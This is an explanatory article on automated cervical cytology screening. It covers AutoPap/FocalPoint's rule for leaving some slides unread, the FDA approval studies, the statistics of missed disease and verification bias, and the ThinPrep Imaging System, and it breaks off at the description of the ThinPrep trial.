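# Automated cervical cytology screening and the slides marked "no further review"

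## Reading cervical slides and what it means to clear one unread

Cervical screening is the routine testing of healthy women for changes in the cervix, the neck of the womb, that could turn into cancer. For most of its history the test has been the Pap smear, named after George Papanicolaou. A doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix, the cells go onto a glass slide, and a laboratory worker searches the slide under a microscope for cells that look abnormal. In Sweden the rate of cervical cancer fell from 20 cases per 100,000 women in 1965 to 6.6 in 2005. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (Bengtsson and Malm, 2014) credits this decline largely to the test.

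Most slides are normal, and engineers have been trying since the 1950s to automate the search for abnormal cells. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a machine, first sold as AutoPap and now as FocalPoint, that ranks slides by how likely they are to contain such cells. The laboratory may report the lowest-ranked slides, up to 25% of those the machine processes successfully, as negative without anyone looking at them. These slides are marked "no further review" (NFR). The other widely sold machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, selects parts of every slide for a person to examine, so no slide goes unread. Whether leaving slides unread is safe depends on how much disease they contain, which is hard to measure.

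### The slide and the search

To make a conventional smear, the doctor or nurse wipes the spatula or brush directly across a piece of glass about 25 by 50 millimetres. The smear typically holds a few hundred thousand cells. A cytoscreener (a cytotechnologist in the United States), usually with about a year of specialised training, reads it first. Bengtsson and Malm describe the cytoscreener going over the slide with a 10x lens, which takes around 1,000 fields of view, and switching to 40x when something looks suspicious. An abnormal cell has a larger nucleus with a more irregular outline. The nucleus takes up more of the cell, and the material inside it looks coarse and unevenly spread.

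Screening is difficult because of the quantity of material, since clear examples of abnormal cells are not hard to recognise. A slide takes five to ten minutes on average. One recommended ceiling is 70 slides in a seven-hour day. Bengtsson and Malm calculate that a cytoscreener working at that ceiling must take in about three fields every second, with full concentration, because the few cells that matter may all lie in one small patch. American rules allow up to 100 slides in eight hours, or less than five minutes each, according to *Informatics applied to cytology*. English guidance is stricter about time at the microscope, with a maximum of five hours a day and a complete break at least every two hours, according to *MAVARIC*, the report by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) on a large English trial of automated reading.

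Readers tend to miss slides with few abnormal cells. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Macios and Nowakowski, 2022) cites an analysis in which 34 of 43 missed slides (79%) held fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of the 45 slides (11%) that readers had correctly called abnormal. On a slide of 300,000 cells, 100 abnormal cells are one in 3,000.

Abnormal slides are also rare, which makes them easier to miss. English laboratories screened 3.6 million women in 2008–9 and reported abnormal results for 6.7% of them. Kitchener and colleagues' referral figures imply that only about one woman in a hundred was referred for further examination because of a high-grade result. A standard laboratory experiment on visual search, by contrast, puts a target in half of its trials. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, research on vigilance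 would predict that people find rare targets less often than common ones. Cytologists judging photographs of cells do miss a larger share of the abnormal ones when those are rare.

Some abnormalities are missed before anyone reads the slide, because the spatula can fail to reach the lesion, or blood and inflammation can hide the cells. Researchers disagree about how many misses come from poor sampling and how many from misreading. In one pooled analysis that Macios and Nowakowski cite, reviewers looked again at 655 slides originally reported as negative and found 340 of them abnormal, which suggests misreading. Other researchers attributed only 5% to 15% of misses to misreading, and one group attributed 81% of the negative tests that preceded a cancer to poor sampling. A better reader, whether a person or a machine, can reduce only the misreading.

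Liquid-based cytology helps somewhat with the second. The doctor or nurse rinses the brush in a vial of preservative, and the laboratory lays a sample of the cells on the slide in a thin, clean layer. Of the two main brands, ThinPrep passes the liquid through a filter, while SurePath concentrates the cells first. Studies disagree on whether the method finds more disease than the conventional smear, but in Britain it sharply reduced the number of slides too poor to read. In Wales, the inadequate rate dropped from 8.6% in 2001/02 to under 2% by 2006/07 (Castanon 2020, *Technological advances*). The method costs more, at least 10 dollars a slide against one or two for a smear. It suits automation because computers have more trouble with clumped and overlapping cells than experienced people do. The laboratory can also test the leftover liquid for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind nearly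 all cervical cancer.

### From the slide to a diagnosis

Diagnosing cervical precancer requires a tissue sample. If a woman's slide is worrying enough, she goes for colposcopy, in which a clinician examines the cervix under magnification and biopsies any area that looks abnormal. A pathologist then grades any precancer as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) from 1 to 3. CIN1 usually goes away by itself, so doctors mostly monitor it. CIN2 and CIN3 are more likely to progress, so doctors generally remove the affected tissue. Most studies therefore count CIN2 or worse, written "CIN2+", as the disease that screening should find, and some also report CIN3+, a stricter standard.

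Cytoscreeners and pathologists grade slides on a separate scale, and Britain and the United States use different words for it. "Dyskaryosis" is the British term for abnormality of the nucleus. In the American Bethesda system, LSIL and HSIL stand for low-grade and high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion. Squamous cells are the flat cells that cover the outer cervix. The last column gives Kitchener and colleagues' figures for the share of women with each result who turn out to have CIN2+.

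| British grade | American (Bethesda) grade | Share with CIN2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative for intraepithelial lesion or malignancy | |
| Inadequate | Unsatisfactory for evaluation | |
| Borderline nuclear change | Atypical squamous or glandular cells | Low-grade: generally 15–20% |
| Mild dyskaryosis | LSIL | Low-grade: generally 15–20% |
| Moderate dyskaryosis | HSIL | High-grade: generally 69–85% |
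| Severe dyskaryosis | HSIL | High-grade: generally 69–85% |

Beyond these lie grades for suspected invasive cancer and for abnormal glandular cells, the kind that line the cervical canal.

In the protocol that Kitchener and colleagues followed, women with moderate dyskaryosis or worse went straight to colposcopy. If the result was borderline or mild, the laboratory ran an HPV test on the leftover liquid. Women who tested positive went to colposcopy, and the rest returned to routine screening. An inadequate slide meant a repeat in three months. Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* that many programmes have since reversed the order, testing for HPV first and using cytology mainly to sort the women who test positive.

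Readers do not agree very well about slides. Four American laboratories that drew on similar populations reported between 3.8% and 9.9% of slides as abnormal, according to Macios and Nowakowski. A study that grades a machine against a panel of cytologists therefore treats the panel's mistakes as correct. Tissue is a more reliable standard. A lesion missed at one reading will often get another before it becomes invasive, because cancer usually takes at least 10 to 12 years to develop after infection and England invited women every three or five years.

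### The second look

Long before any machine arrived, laboratories had ways of checking for what their readers missed. In the United States, they rescreen 10% of negative slides. Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani (2011), in *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, trace random rescreening to a federal law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. New York's version, published by the state's Wadsworth Center (2016), requires a laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the slides that each cytotechnologist has called negative. The laboratory must choose them at random and include slides from women at higher risk. The College of American Pathologists still has the rule in its checklist, and its magazine, CAP Today, reports that the 10% should now include negative slides from women who tested positive for HPV.

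If the choice is purely random, a 10% rescreen of negative slides can catch at most about a tenth of those wrongly called negative, because only one person reads the rest before the laboratory reports them. Rescreening works better as a check on cytotechnologists, since the errors of one who misses a lot will eventually show up in the sample.

British laboratories adopted rapid review, in which a second person quickly scans every slide that the first reader called negative or inadequate. Castanon dates the proposal to 1995 and says rapid review was preferred because it was at least as good at preventing false negatives as a full second reading of 10% of negatives. The recommended time was originally 60 seconds a slide and rose to 90 seconds with liquid-based cytology. By about 1999, 96% of English laboratories were using rapid review, and at least two laboratories in Wales mixed known abnormal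 slides into the pile to see whether the reviewers would notice them.

The two systems take roughly similar amounts of labour, since a full reading of five to ten minutes, spread over ten negative slides, averages 30 to 60 seconds per slide. But the baseline for judging a machine differs, because an American laboratory that releases a slide unread usually skips one human reading, while a British laboratory skips two unless it keeps the rapid review.

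### Clearing slides by score

Automated rule-out means letting a machine declare a case normal so that no human examines it. Suppose a laboratory has N slides, of which D come from women with disease, say CIN2+. The machine gives every slide a score, higher for more suspicious, and the laboratory sets a threshold. Slides that score below the threshold are cleared: the laboratory reports them as negative, unread. Everything else goes to a human. If the machine clears K slides and k of those come from women with disease, two numbers describe the result:

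- share cleared = K / N
- missed share = k / D

The share of slides cleared measures the work saved, and the share of abnormal slides cleared by mistake measures what the machine misses. With a higher threshold, the machine clears more slides, and the missed share either rises or stays the same. Neither number means much alone. A machine that clears ten slides out of 10,000 will probably miss nothing, but it will save almost no time.

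Medical papers more often report three standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of women with disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of women without disease whom it calls negative. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, so it looks only at the women whom the test has called negative and asks how many of them are really free of disease. For a clearing rule, with every uncleared slide counted as flagged:

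- sensitivity = (D − k) / D, which is one minus the missed share
- specificity = (K − k) / (N − D)
- negative predictive value = (K − k) / K

Specificity looks very poor here, around 25% for a rule that clears a quarter of the slides. This isn't a flaw in the rule, because someone still reads each flagged slide as before. Negative predictive value, by contrast, makes almost any rule look excellent.

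If a hypothetical laboratory had 10,000 slides, 100 of them from women with disease, and cleared 2,500 at random, then on average 25 of the cleared slides would be from women with disease and 2,475 would not. The negative predictive value would be 2,475 / 2,500, or 99%. The laboratory could truthfully advertise that 99% of cleared women were free of disease, even though this procedure would miss a quarter of all the women with disease.

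| Rule, clearing 2,500 of 10,000 slides | Diseased slides cleared | Negative predictive value | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 25 | 99.0% | 25% |
| Mediocre machine | 10 | 99.6% | 10% |
| Good machine | 2 | 99.92% | 2% |

The reason is simple algebra. If p = D / N is the proportion of slides with disease, then

negative predictive value = 1 − p × (missed share / share cleared).

Clearing slides at random clears the same share of abnormal slides as normal ones, so the negative predictive value is 1 − p, where p is the proportion of slides that are abnormal. A perfect rule clears no abnormal slides and scores 100%. When p is 1%, random clearing already scores 99%, so any rule that performs between random and perfect scores between 99% and 100%.

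A negative predictive value from one population therefore does not apply to another where disease is more or less common. If the good machine were used in a clinic where 10% of slides come from women with disease, and its two shares stayed the same, its negative predictive value would fall to 99.2%, barely above the lottery's in the original laboratory.

The missed share does not have this defect, but its precision depends on how many women with disease a study includes. Even a study of 10,000 slides can give an imprecise estimate if few of the women have disease. If 2 of 100 diseased slides are cleared, the missed share is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%.

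### The disease that nobody finds

The example so far assumes that someone knows which 100 women have disease, but in practice nobody does. Women go to colposcopy because a reading or a test found something. Those who are negative on every reading don't get a biopsy, so any CIN2+ they have goes uncounted. This verification bias makes every test in the study look more sensitive than it is.

Suppose that manual and machine-assisted reading of the same slides find 90 women with CIN2+ between them. Both methods find 70 of these women, manual reading alone finds 12 and machine-assisted reading alone finds 8, so the totals are 82 for manual reading and 78 for machine-assisted reading. If no other women have the disease, the sensitivity of manual reading is 82 / 90, or 91%. If both methods missed a further 30 women, it is 82 / 120, or 68%. The data can't show which is correct. But the ratio of the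 two sensitivities is 78 / 82, or 0.95, however many cases both methods missed. This ratio is the relative sensitivity, and Kitchener and colleagues used it as their main measure for this reason. Missing a few dozen cases has little effect on the estimate of specificity, because there are tens of thousands of healthy women. May (1974) examined a published set of cervical screening results and found that the error rates estimated from it were highly uncertain.

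If a study lets the machine clear slides and nobody then reads them or tests the women in some other way, the study will find no disease among them, and the measured missed share will be zero whatever the true share is. A proper study therefore has to have people read the cleared slides anyway, preferably without knowing that the machine cleared them. Even then, the missed share is a fraction of detected disease, not of all disease. Both the machine and the reader may well miss the disease on a slide with only 40 abnormal cells. If such slides are common, the uncounted disease will be disproportionately among the cleared slides, and the true missed share will be higher than the measured one.

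How much this matters depends on the decision. A laboratory estimating what it would lose by no longer reading the cleared slides can reasonably ignore disease that its own readers would have missed. The women whose slides were cleared might disagree, particularly once a more sensitive test is available.

Researchers can recover part of the missing count by examining some of the women who tested negative on every test. A German team, reporting in *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, invited a random 5% of women who were negative on both cytology and HPV testing to come for colposcopy. If everyone invited attends, each case found in such a sample represents about 20 in the whole group, so one case more or less changes the estimate a great deal. Many healthy women also have to undergo an uncomfortable examination. The alternative is to wait and see who develops cancer.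 Macios and Nowakowski report that European guidelines recommend reviewing the screening history of every woman who develops cervical cancer and having her earlier negative slides reread, mixed in with ordinary ones.

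## AutoPap, 1995 to 2001: from rechecking slides to archiving a quarter of them unread

NeoPath began in Redmond, Washington, in January 1989 and brought its machine to market in two stages. At its first share offering, the company expected its first product to look for mistakes among slides that a cytotechnologist had already read, according to *NeoPath* in The Gray Sheet, a medical-device trade publication. Trials of a second version, for screening unread slides, would begin in 1995. Rechecking carried much less risk than screening. Picking a healthy woman's slide would waste a few minutes of the laboratory's time, and missing an abnormal one would leave the woman no worse off than if nobody had rechecked it.

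The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the application for this first machine, the AutoPap 300 QC, on 24 February 1995 and approved it on 29 September, according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. The approval let laboratories use the machine to choose slides for their quality-control rescreen instead of choosing them at random (In Vivo, 1996). People still read every slide as usual. SmithKline Beecham's laboratory division, a large commercial laboratory, agreed to take 12 to 15 machines within a month of approval and bought ten more in June 1997, according to The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory executives.

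The main rival was PAPNET, from Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, which the FDA approved on 8 November 1995 as an addition to the ordinary Pap test. PAPNET used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to pick out the 128 images on a slide most likely to show abnormal cells. A cytotechnologist or pathologist then looked at the images on a monitor and made the diagnosis. A Neuromedical Systems executive told The Dark Report that "a human should make the ultimate diagnosis".

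PAPNET was expensive and awkward to use. Laboratories had to send their slides to scanning centres in Suffern, Amsterdam or Hong Kong and wait for the slides and images to come back. Neuromedical charged them 18 dollars a slide and suggested billing the patient 35. In January 1998 pathologists at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology published a test of PAPNET, according to a newspaper article reprinted in The Dark Report. Among 5,478 smears that technicians had called normal, PAPNET found six with unusual cells, and an expert panel judged none of the six to be even precancerous. Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2009), in *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, attribute PAPNET's disappearance from the American market to its cost per abnormal case and its cumbersome logistics. Because PAPNET rechecked slides that someone had already read in full, it could only add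 to a laboratory's costs. NeoPath promised that its second product would eliminate some human readings.

### How the machine scores a slide

The details below come from NeoPath's patents and from the successor machine's manual, published by BD (2022), which now owns the technology.

A laboratory worker puts a barcode on each slide, loads the slides into trays and places up to 36 trays in the machine. The machine reads the barcode and touches the slide to find how its surface lies. It then scans the whole specimen at low power to build a three-dimensional map, according to Oncology News International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*. Software then marks the areas where abnormal cells may lie, and the machine goes back to those areas at high magnification (Frost, Hayenga and colleagues, 1999, *Cytological slide scoring apparatus*).

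Cells on a smear lie singly, in groups, or in thick clumps where they overlap, and the machine has a separate program for each. NeoPath's patent on the program for thick clumps, *Apparatus for automated identification of thick cell groupings on a biological specimen*, compares the analysis to a cytologist's judgement of size, shape, texture and density. The engineers trained the programs on cells that people had labelled. The software scores each field of view and combines these scores into one slide score between 0 and 1.0, with higher scores for more suspicious slides.

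NeoPath had first applied to patent the general idea in February 1992. *Method for identifying normal biomedical specimens* (1998) describes software that measures features of the objects in an image and combines all the measurements to decide whether the whole specimen is normal. Calling a slide normal is harder in one way than calling it abnormal, because the machine has to check the whole slide and find nothing abnormal, whereas a single convincing group of cells is enough to make a slide abnormal.

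For that reason the machine also has to detect slides it can't assess. The slide, coverslip and glue must together be between 0.98 and 1.90 millimetres thick in the scanned area. The machine can also reject a slide because of dust, fingerprints, a cytotechnologist's pen marks, or staining that blurs the detail inside the nuclei. After each tray it tests its own optics and mechanics. If it fails, it recalibrates and repeats the tests up to four times, then stops processing if the failure persists.

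Each slide ends up with one or more of these results:

| Result | Which slides | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| No further review (NFR) | Low score, and the slide passed the quality checks | May report the slide as negative and archive it unread |
| Review | The other slides that the machine processed successfully | A cytotechnologist reads the slide |
| Quality-control review | The highest-ranked review slides | A second person rereads those that the first called negative |
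| Process review | Slides that the machine rejected or could not scan properly | A cytotechnologist reads the whole slide |
| Rerun | Slides in an interrupted run, for example after a power failure | Puts the slide through again, or has someone read it |

The machine also ranks the review slides and divides them into five equal groups, or quintiles, with the most suspicious fifth first. The ranking applies only within a "print set", the batch of slides whose results the laboratory prints together. In a sample report in BD's manual, one slide is ranked 27/41, meaning it is the 27th most suspicious of 41. The same slide could rank tenth or fortieth in a different batch. BD advises laboratories to print at regular intervals so that the batches stay about the same size.

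In the 1998 system, the cytotechnologist received the slide's ranking on a printout and then searched the slide as usual. The company later added a microscope that guides the cytotechnologist to selected fields.

### A fixed score or a quota

The ranks are purely relative, but the clearing rule is not. Clearing the bottom quarter of every batch would be dangerous. Suppose a clinic for women with earlier abnormal results sends in 100 slides, of which 80 are abnormal. A quota of 25 would clear at least five abnormal slides, because only 20 are normal. With a fixed score as the cut-off, the machine might clear 15 slides from the same batch, nearly all of them normal.

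But a fixed score does not adjust for differences in how laboratories stain and fix their slides, or for changes in one laboratory's stain over time. If a new bottle of stain made every nucleus look paler, scores might fall on all slides. With the same cut-off, the machine would then clear more slides, including some abnormal ones.

Pantanowitz and colleagues describe the NFR slides as those scoring below a "primary threshold", but NeoPath's engineers designed a threshold that moves. *Method for cytological system dynamic normalization* (Frost, Lee and colleagues, 1997) describes a system that calibrates the threshold at the start, adjusts it as new slides arrive, and then certifies the results batch by batch. A companion patent, *Method and apparatus for integrating an automated system to a laboratory* (Ellison, Kuan and colleagues, 1997), covers the preliminary step of testing a set of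 the laboratory's own slides against standard criteria. BD still carries out a similar compatibility assessment before a laboratory starts using the machine.

An adjustable threshold can compensate for a gradual change in staining, but in principle it can also mask a gradual increase in disease. If scores rise slowly, the software cannot directly distinguish darker staining from more disease among the women screened, and raising the threshold is right only if the staining has changed. How much this matters depends on how far and how fast the threshold can move. Patents describe designs, and the machines that laboratories bought may have had different settings. Still, the approved wording, "up to 25%", fits a moving threshold with a ceiling better than it fits a quota, which would clear exactly 25% every time.

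### The panel says no, then yes

The FDA's *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994) explained what evidence the agency wanted for machines of this kind. It noted that American laboratories handled over 50 million Pap tests a year and called about 2 million of them abnormal, so a small difference in a device's performance could have major consequences. If every laboratory used a machine that missed one in a hundred abnormal slides, about 20,000 would be missed each year.

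The FDA ranked the possible standards of truth, putting follow-up of women to see who developed disease first, then biopsy, then colposcopy with samples from any suspicious area. For machines that read ordinary smears, it would also accept a weaker standard, in which experts reread the slides without knowing the earlier results and a referee settled disagreements. It would treat studies of archived slides as feasibility studies only. When a machine sends a slide straight to the archive, no one has an opportunity to intervene, and the FDA warned that even "black box-type" devices that leave people little such opportunity might need extra validation of their software.

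The FDA received NeoPath's application to use AutoPap for primary screening on 6 June 1996. That September, the agency's panel of outside advisers on hematology and pathology devices recommended against it. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* later reported that the panel wanted further prospective studies, which collect new slides as they come in, to compare AutoPap's review with the usual human review. The request suggests that the first application relied heavily on archived slides, which were not sufficient evidence under the 1994 guidance.

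Japan approved the machine for primary screening in March 1997, while NeoPath was running the new study. The company sent the FDA its new data in August. The panel met again on 28 January 1998 and this time voted 8 to 0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The Dark Report covered the vote at length but did not list the conditions. The FDA approved the machine on 5 May.

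### The approval study

*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998), by Wilbur, Prey, Miller and colleagues, reports the study that changed the panel's mind. The laboratories put the same slides through two procedures.

In the first procedure, which represented current practice, a cytotechnologist read every slide and the laboratory rescreened a random 10% for quality control. In the second, the same slides then went through AutoPap. The laboratory archived roughly the lowest-ranking 25% as normal. Cytotechnologists read the other 75% with a report giving each slide's ranking score, and the laboratory rescreened roughly the highest-ranking 15% for quality control. If the two procedures disagreed on a slide's diagnosis or on whether it was good enough to read, a further process determined the correct answer.

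The AutoPap procedure did better at finding abnormal slides, whether the threshold was atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance (ASCUS) or low-grade lesions (LSIL). The two procedures were equivalent at identifying unsatisfactory slides and slides of limited quality. Wilbur and colleagues describe all the results as statistically significant and report that specificity also improved. Their abstract doesn't give sensitivity for each grade, a separate result for high-grade lesions (HSIL), or the number of abnormal slides in the archived quarter, which is the most important figure for judging automated rule-out.

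Oncology News International reported that, with AutoPap, the laboratories in the study caught "33% more abnormal cells", including two possible cancers that technicians had missed, and did 16% better on false positives. The first figure is hard to interpret because the study compared slides, not cells. If the laboratories found a third more abnormal slides with AutoPap, they can have found at most 75% of them under current practice, which would be a very poor result. If they instead missed a third fewer, the improvement would be much smaller. For example, a laboratory that had been finding 80% of abnormal slides would now find about 87%.

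Reports also differ on the size of the study. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* put it at more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. A few months earlier, The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* on the coming panel meeting gave the company's figure as about 31,500. The most likely explanation is that NeoPath collected 31,500 slides and analysed 25,000 of them, although neither publication says so. In that case, about a fifth of the slides were left out of the analysis, and it would be useful to know why. Leaving out slides that the machine could not process would be harmless, since a person reads those anyway.

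A more serious limitation is how the study established the truth. If a woman had precancer, the cytotechnologist could call her smear negative and AutoPap could then send it to the archive. Because the two procedures agreed, the slide did not qualify for the truth process, and the study counted it as a correct negative. Only slides that a human had flagged could count as AutoPap's mistakes. The comparison between the two procedures is still valid, but the study could not measure how much disease the archived slides held.

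In *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, an evidence review for the US government, McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999) advised researchers to avoid this type of design, which leaves slides unchecked when two tests agree. They had too little data on AutoPap as a primary screener to assess its cost-effectiveness, and they asked for comparisons with colposcopy or tissue, including a random sample of women who tested negative. They had good reason to distrust a human negative as a standard, because the few studies they found that avoided the bias from unchecked negatives, in ordinary low-risk populations, put the sensitivity of the Pap test at 51%.

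### What the label allowed

The FDA approved the machine only for conventional smears and only for use by trained laboratory staff working under a qualified supervisor or director, according to the approval record reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*.

A laboratory could archive without human review at most 25% of the slides that the machine processed successfully. NeoPath had requested this limit. Its chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report that the company thought the machine could handle more but deliberately chose 25% because it could demonstrate superiority at that rate. He expected to win approval for higher rates as the software improved. More than a decade later, Pantanowitz and colleagues still gave the limit as 25%.

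The 25% ceiling applies to the slides left after a laboratory removes those that are high risk and those the machine can't process. If a laboratory receives 10,000 slides and removes 1,000 for the first reason and 500 for the second, it can clear at most a quarter of the remaining 8,500. That is 2,125 slides, or about 21% of the total.

The machine also had to select at least 15% of the successfully processed slides for a second human review. This was more than the usual 10% rescreen and, more importantly, it targeted the most suspicious slides. Some of these are found to be abnormal at the first reading and don't need a quality check, so BD's manual has the laboratory calculate the 15% and make up any shortfall from the next-highest-ranked slides.

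The third limit kept "high risk" slides out of the machine. These are slides for which the doctor has requested special handling, for example because of an earlier abnormal result, HPV or HIV infection, or bleeding after the menopause, and any others that the laboratory's own procedures single out. The rule protects the women most likely to have disease, and it keeps the batch of 80 abnormal slides in the earlier example from reaching the machine. However, it works only if the laboratory knows the woman's history. If she has changed doctors and the new one leaves the form blank, the machine processes her slide with the rest.

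These limits also reduced the savings. Nelson told analysts that primary screening with AutoPap would cut labour costs by 25% and raise productivity by 33%, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Primary Screener Use Would Reduce Labor Costs 25%*. The two figures appear to make the same claim, since a laboratory that reads 75 slides instead of 100 can handle a third more with the same staff. But the second reviews also take time. For 10,000 successfully processed slides, the laboratory would do 7,500 first readings and 1,500 second ones, or 9,000 in all, compared with 10,000 first readings and a little over 900 rescreens under the old rules. The saving is about 18%, before counting the price of the machine. Oncology News International put the extra charge for an AutoPap slide at 8 to 12 dollars, compared with 30 to 40 for PAPNET.

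### Whether the whole system can beat current practice

NeoPath argued that AutoPap may clear a few abnormal slides, but that the system as a whole more than makes up for them by sending the right slides for a second look. This is possible, and simple algebra shows when it is true.

Let *s* be the share of abnormal slides that a first reader finds, and *r* the share of the first reader's misses that a second reader finds when given the slide. Let *m* be the machine's missed share. Finally, let *q* be the fraction of the first reader's misses that the ranking sends for a second look. Then:

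- current practice finds s + (1 − s) × 0.10 × r
- the AutoPap system finds (1 − m) × [s + (1 − s) × q × r]

Suppose each reader finds 80% of the abnormal slides they read, the machine clears 5% of abnormal slides, and the ranking sends 60% of the remaining misses for a second look. These numbers are invented but not unrealistic. The table adds a third procedure, in which the laboratory uses the ranking to choose which slides get a second look but still reads every slide.

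| Per 1,000 abnormal slides | Found at first reading | Found at second reading | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 800 | 16 | 816 |
| AutoPap, with a quarter of all slides unread | 760 | 91 | 851 |
| AutoPap ranking, with every slide read | 800 | 91 | 891 |

The AutoPap system therefore misses fewer abnormal slides than manual screening with a random 10% rescreen, even though 50 abnormal slides go straight to the archive. With these numbers, it would keep that advantage until the machine cleared about 89 of the 1,000 abnormal slides. Random rescreening at that rate is a weak safeguard, so it is easy to improve on.

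But the result depends on how many of the first reader's misses the second reader finds. A second person may well miss a slide with too few abnormal cells for the first to notice. If the second reader finds only 40% of the misses and the machine performs the same, current practice finds 808 abnormal slides and AutoPap 806, so AutoPap no longer has an advantage. The panel was therefore right to ask for a prospective study, and that study's favourable result matters for the same reason.

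But the third row of the table shows a gap in the argument, because all of AutoPap's advantage in this example comes from the second looks. Leaving a quarter of the slides unread saves work but misses 40 abnormal slides that a reader would have found. A laboratory could have had the second looks and still read every slide, because in 1995 the FDA had approved the AutoPap 300 QC for choosing slides to recheck. The approval study compared the new system with random rescreening. A comparison with the QC, NeoPath's earlier product, would have come much closer to showing how many abnormal slides a laboratory misses by leaving some unread.

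This calculation leaves out a possible benefit of clearing slides. Cytotechnologists may read slides better when they have fewer of them, and abnormal slides make up a slightly larger share of those that remain. If 1% of all slides are abnormal and the machine clears 5% of the abnormal ones, that share rises only to about 1.27%.

The total also does not show the change in who benefits. A woman whose abnormal slide is archived gains nothing from a second look at someone else's. A laboratory director may reasonably accept that trade if the total improves, just as a screening programme accepts that any human reader will miss abnormalities in some women. How acceptable the trade is depends on the true size of *m*, which the published summary of the approval study did not establish.

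### SurePath slides and new owners

NeoPath was sold not long after the approval. Its shares had peaked at 30.50 dollars in September 1996, the month of the panel's refusal, and stood at 4.50 in June 1999, when AutoCyte agreed to buy the company, according to The Seattle Times' *Neopath Being Sold To Autocyte* (1999). AutoCyte, of Burlington, North Carolina, made the liquid-based slides now known as SurePath. The combined business became TriPath Imaging and later part of BD, and AutoPap became FocalPoint. BD also came to hold PAPNET's approval, which was withdrawn in June 2009.

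The purchase brought together a machine approved only for conventional smears and a company whose liquid-based slides were meant to replace them. The two firms were already running a joint trial of AutoPap on AutoCyte's slides and planned to submit the results in the second half of 1999. They needed separate evidence because cells lie differently on a liquid-based slide, so a score that means "probably normal" on a smear might not mean the same on the new slides. The current machine has a separate operating mode for each kind of slide, and the operator changes modes by inserting a special "switch slide" in the tray.

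Pantanowitz and colleagues date the FDA's approval for these slides to 2001. The approval's wording, reproduced on PubAnnotation, kept the same three limits that applied to smears.

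## The ThinPrep Imaging System and the FocalPoint Guided Screener: machines that choose what a human looks at

The ThinPrep Imaging System, built by Cytyc, the Massachusetts company behind ThinPrep slides, selects 22 small areas of each slide for a cytotechnologist to examine. The FDA approved it on 6 June 2003. It does not score or rank slides, and it clears none without human review. FocalPoint's owners later added a similar feature, the Guided Screener, which shows the cytotechnologist up to ten areas. With either machine, the cytotechnologist usually sees only a fraction of the slide. This is called guided reading.

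AutoPap had needed two meetings of the FDA's advisory panel. The FDA did not send the ThinPrep application to the panel because it judged that the application largely duplicated information the panel had already reviewed, according to the approval summary reproduced in Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*.

### Twenty-two fields out of 120

The laboratory makes the slides on a ThinPrep processor and must use Cytyc's own stain. The software selects cells partly by how dark their nuclei are, so a paler or darker stain could presumably change the selection. A worker loads up to 250 slides into the Image Processor, which scans each one and stores the positions of 22 fields of view in a database.

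The slide then goes to a cytotechnologist at a Review Scope, a microscope with a motorised stage that moves from one stored field to the next. If all 22 fields look normal, the cytotechnologist reports the slide as negative. If any field looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist marks it, and the microscope then steps through the whole slide in about 120 fields. Cytyc's original instructions require a person to examine the selected fields of every imaged slide. A person reads the full slide if the machine fails to image it, which happened with 7.1% of slides in the approval trial, most often because of air bubbles.

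The number of fields came from a small experiment in which two cytotechnologists read 208 slides manually and then again with the machine, which showed them different numbers of fields. One of the cytotechnologists had 18 abnormal slides to find.

| Abnormal slides missed | Manual reading | 15 fields | 20 fields | 25 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologist A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cytotechnologist B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

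Both readers missed more slides with 25 fields than with 20. If the 25 fields included the same 20, the readers saw everything they had seen before and more, so the extra misses must have come from variation in the readers between sessions, not from the machine. With so few abnormal slides, this variation could easily hide any real effect of the number of fields. Cytyc settled on 20 and added two more fields from a program that looks for clusters of cells.

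A more demanding test used 33 slides from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer, including some slides with only 5 to 20 cancer cells. On every slide, the 22 fields contained cells abnormal enough to prompt a full reading. Two slides had no cancer cells in the selected fields, but those fields contained 45 high-grade cells on one slide and 17 atypical glandular cells on the other. These results are reassuring for cancer, but 33 slides are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

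Precancer and glandular disease are harder to detect. The Integrated Imager is a later machine that scans the slide on the cytotechnologist's own microscope. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* for it reports how often a cytotechnologist saw nothing abnormal in the 22 fields of a slide that experts had called abnormal. With the original Imaging System, this happened in 2.0% of readings for HSIL, 2.8% for LSIL and 25.0% for atypical squamous cells. For atypical glandular cells, it happened in 35.7% of readings with the original system and 44.4% with the newer machine. The glandular percentages are consistent with about ten slides read three times each, so they are very rough. But a typical glandular slide had only two abnormal fields out of 22, compared with 20 for a typical HSIL slide, which leaves much less room for error by the machine or the reader.

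### The ThinPrep trial

Cytyc sponsored a trial at four American laboratories, and Biscotti and colleagues published it in 2005. A cytotechnologist read each slide manually. At least 48 days later, the same cytotechnologist read it again with the machine, with the slides reordered and the earlier result hidden. If a slide went to a pathologist, the same pathologist saw it both times. Both readings used the same stained slide, so differences in slide preparation cannot explain the results.

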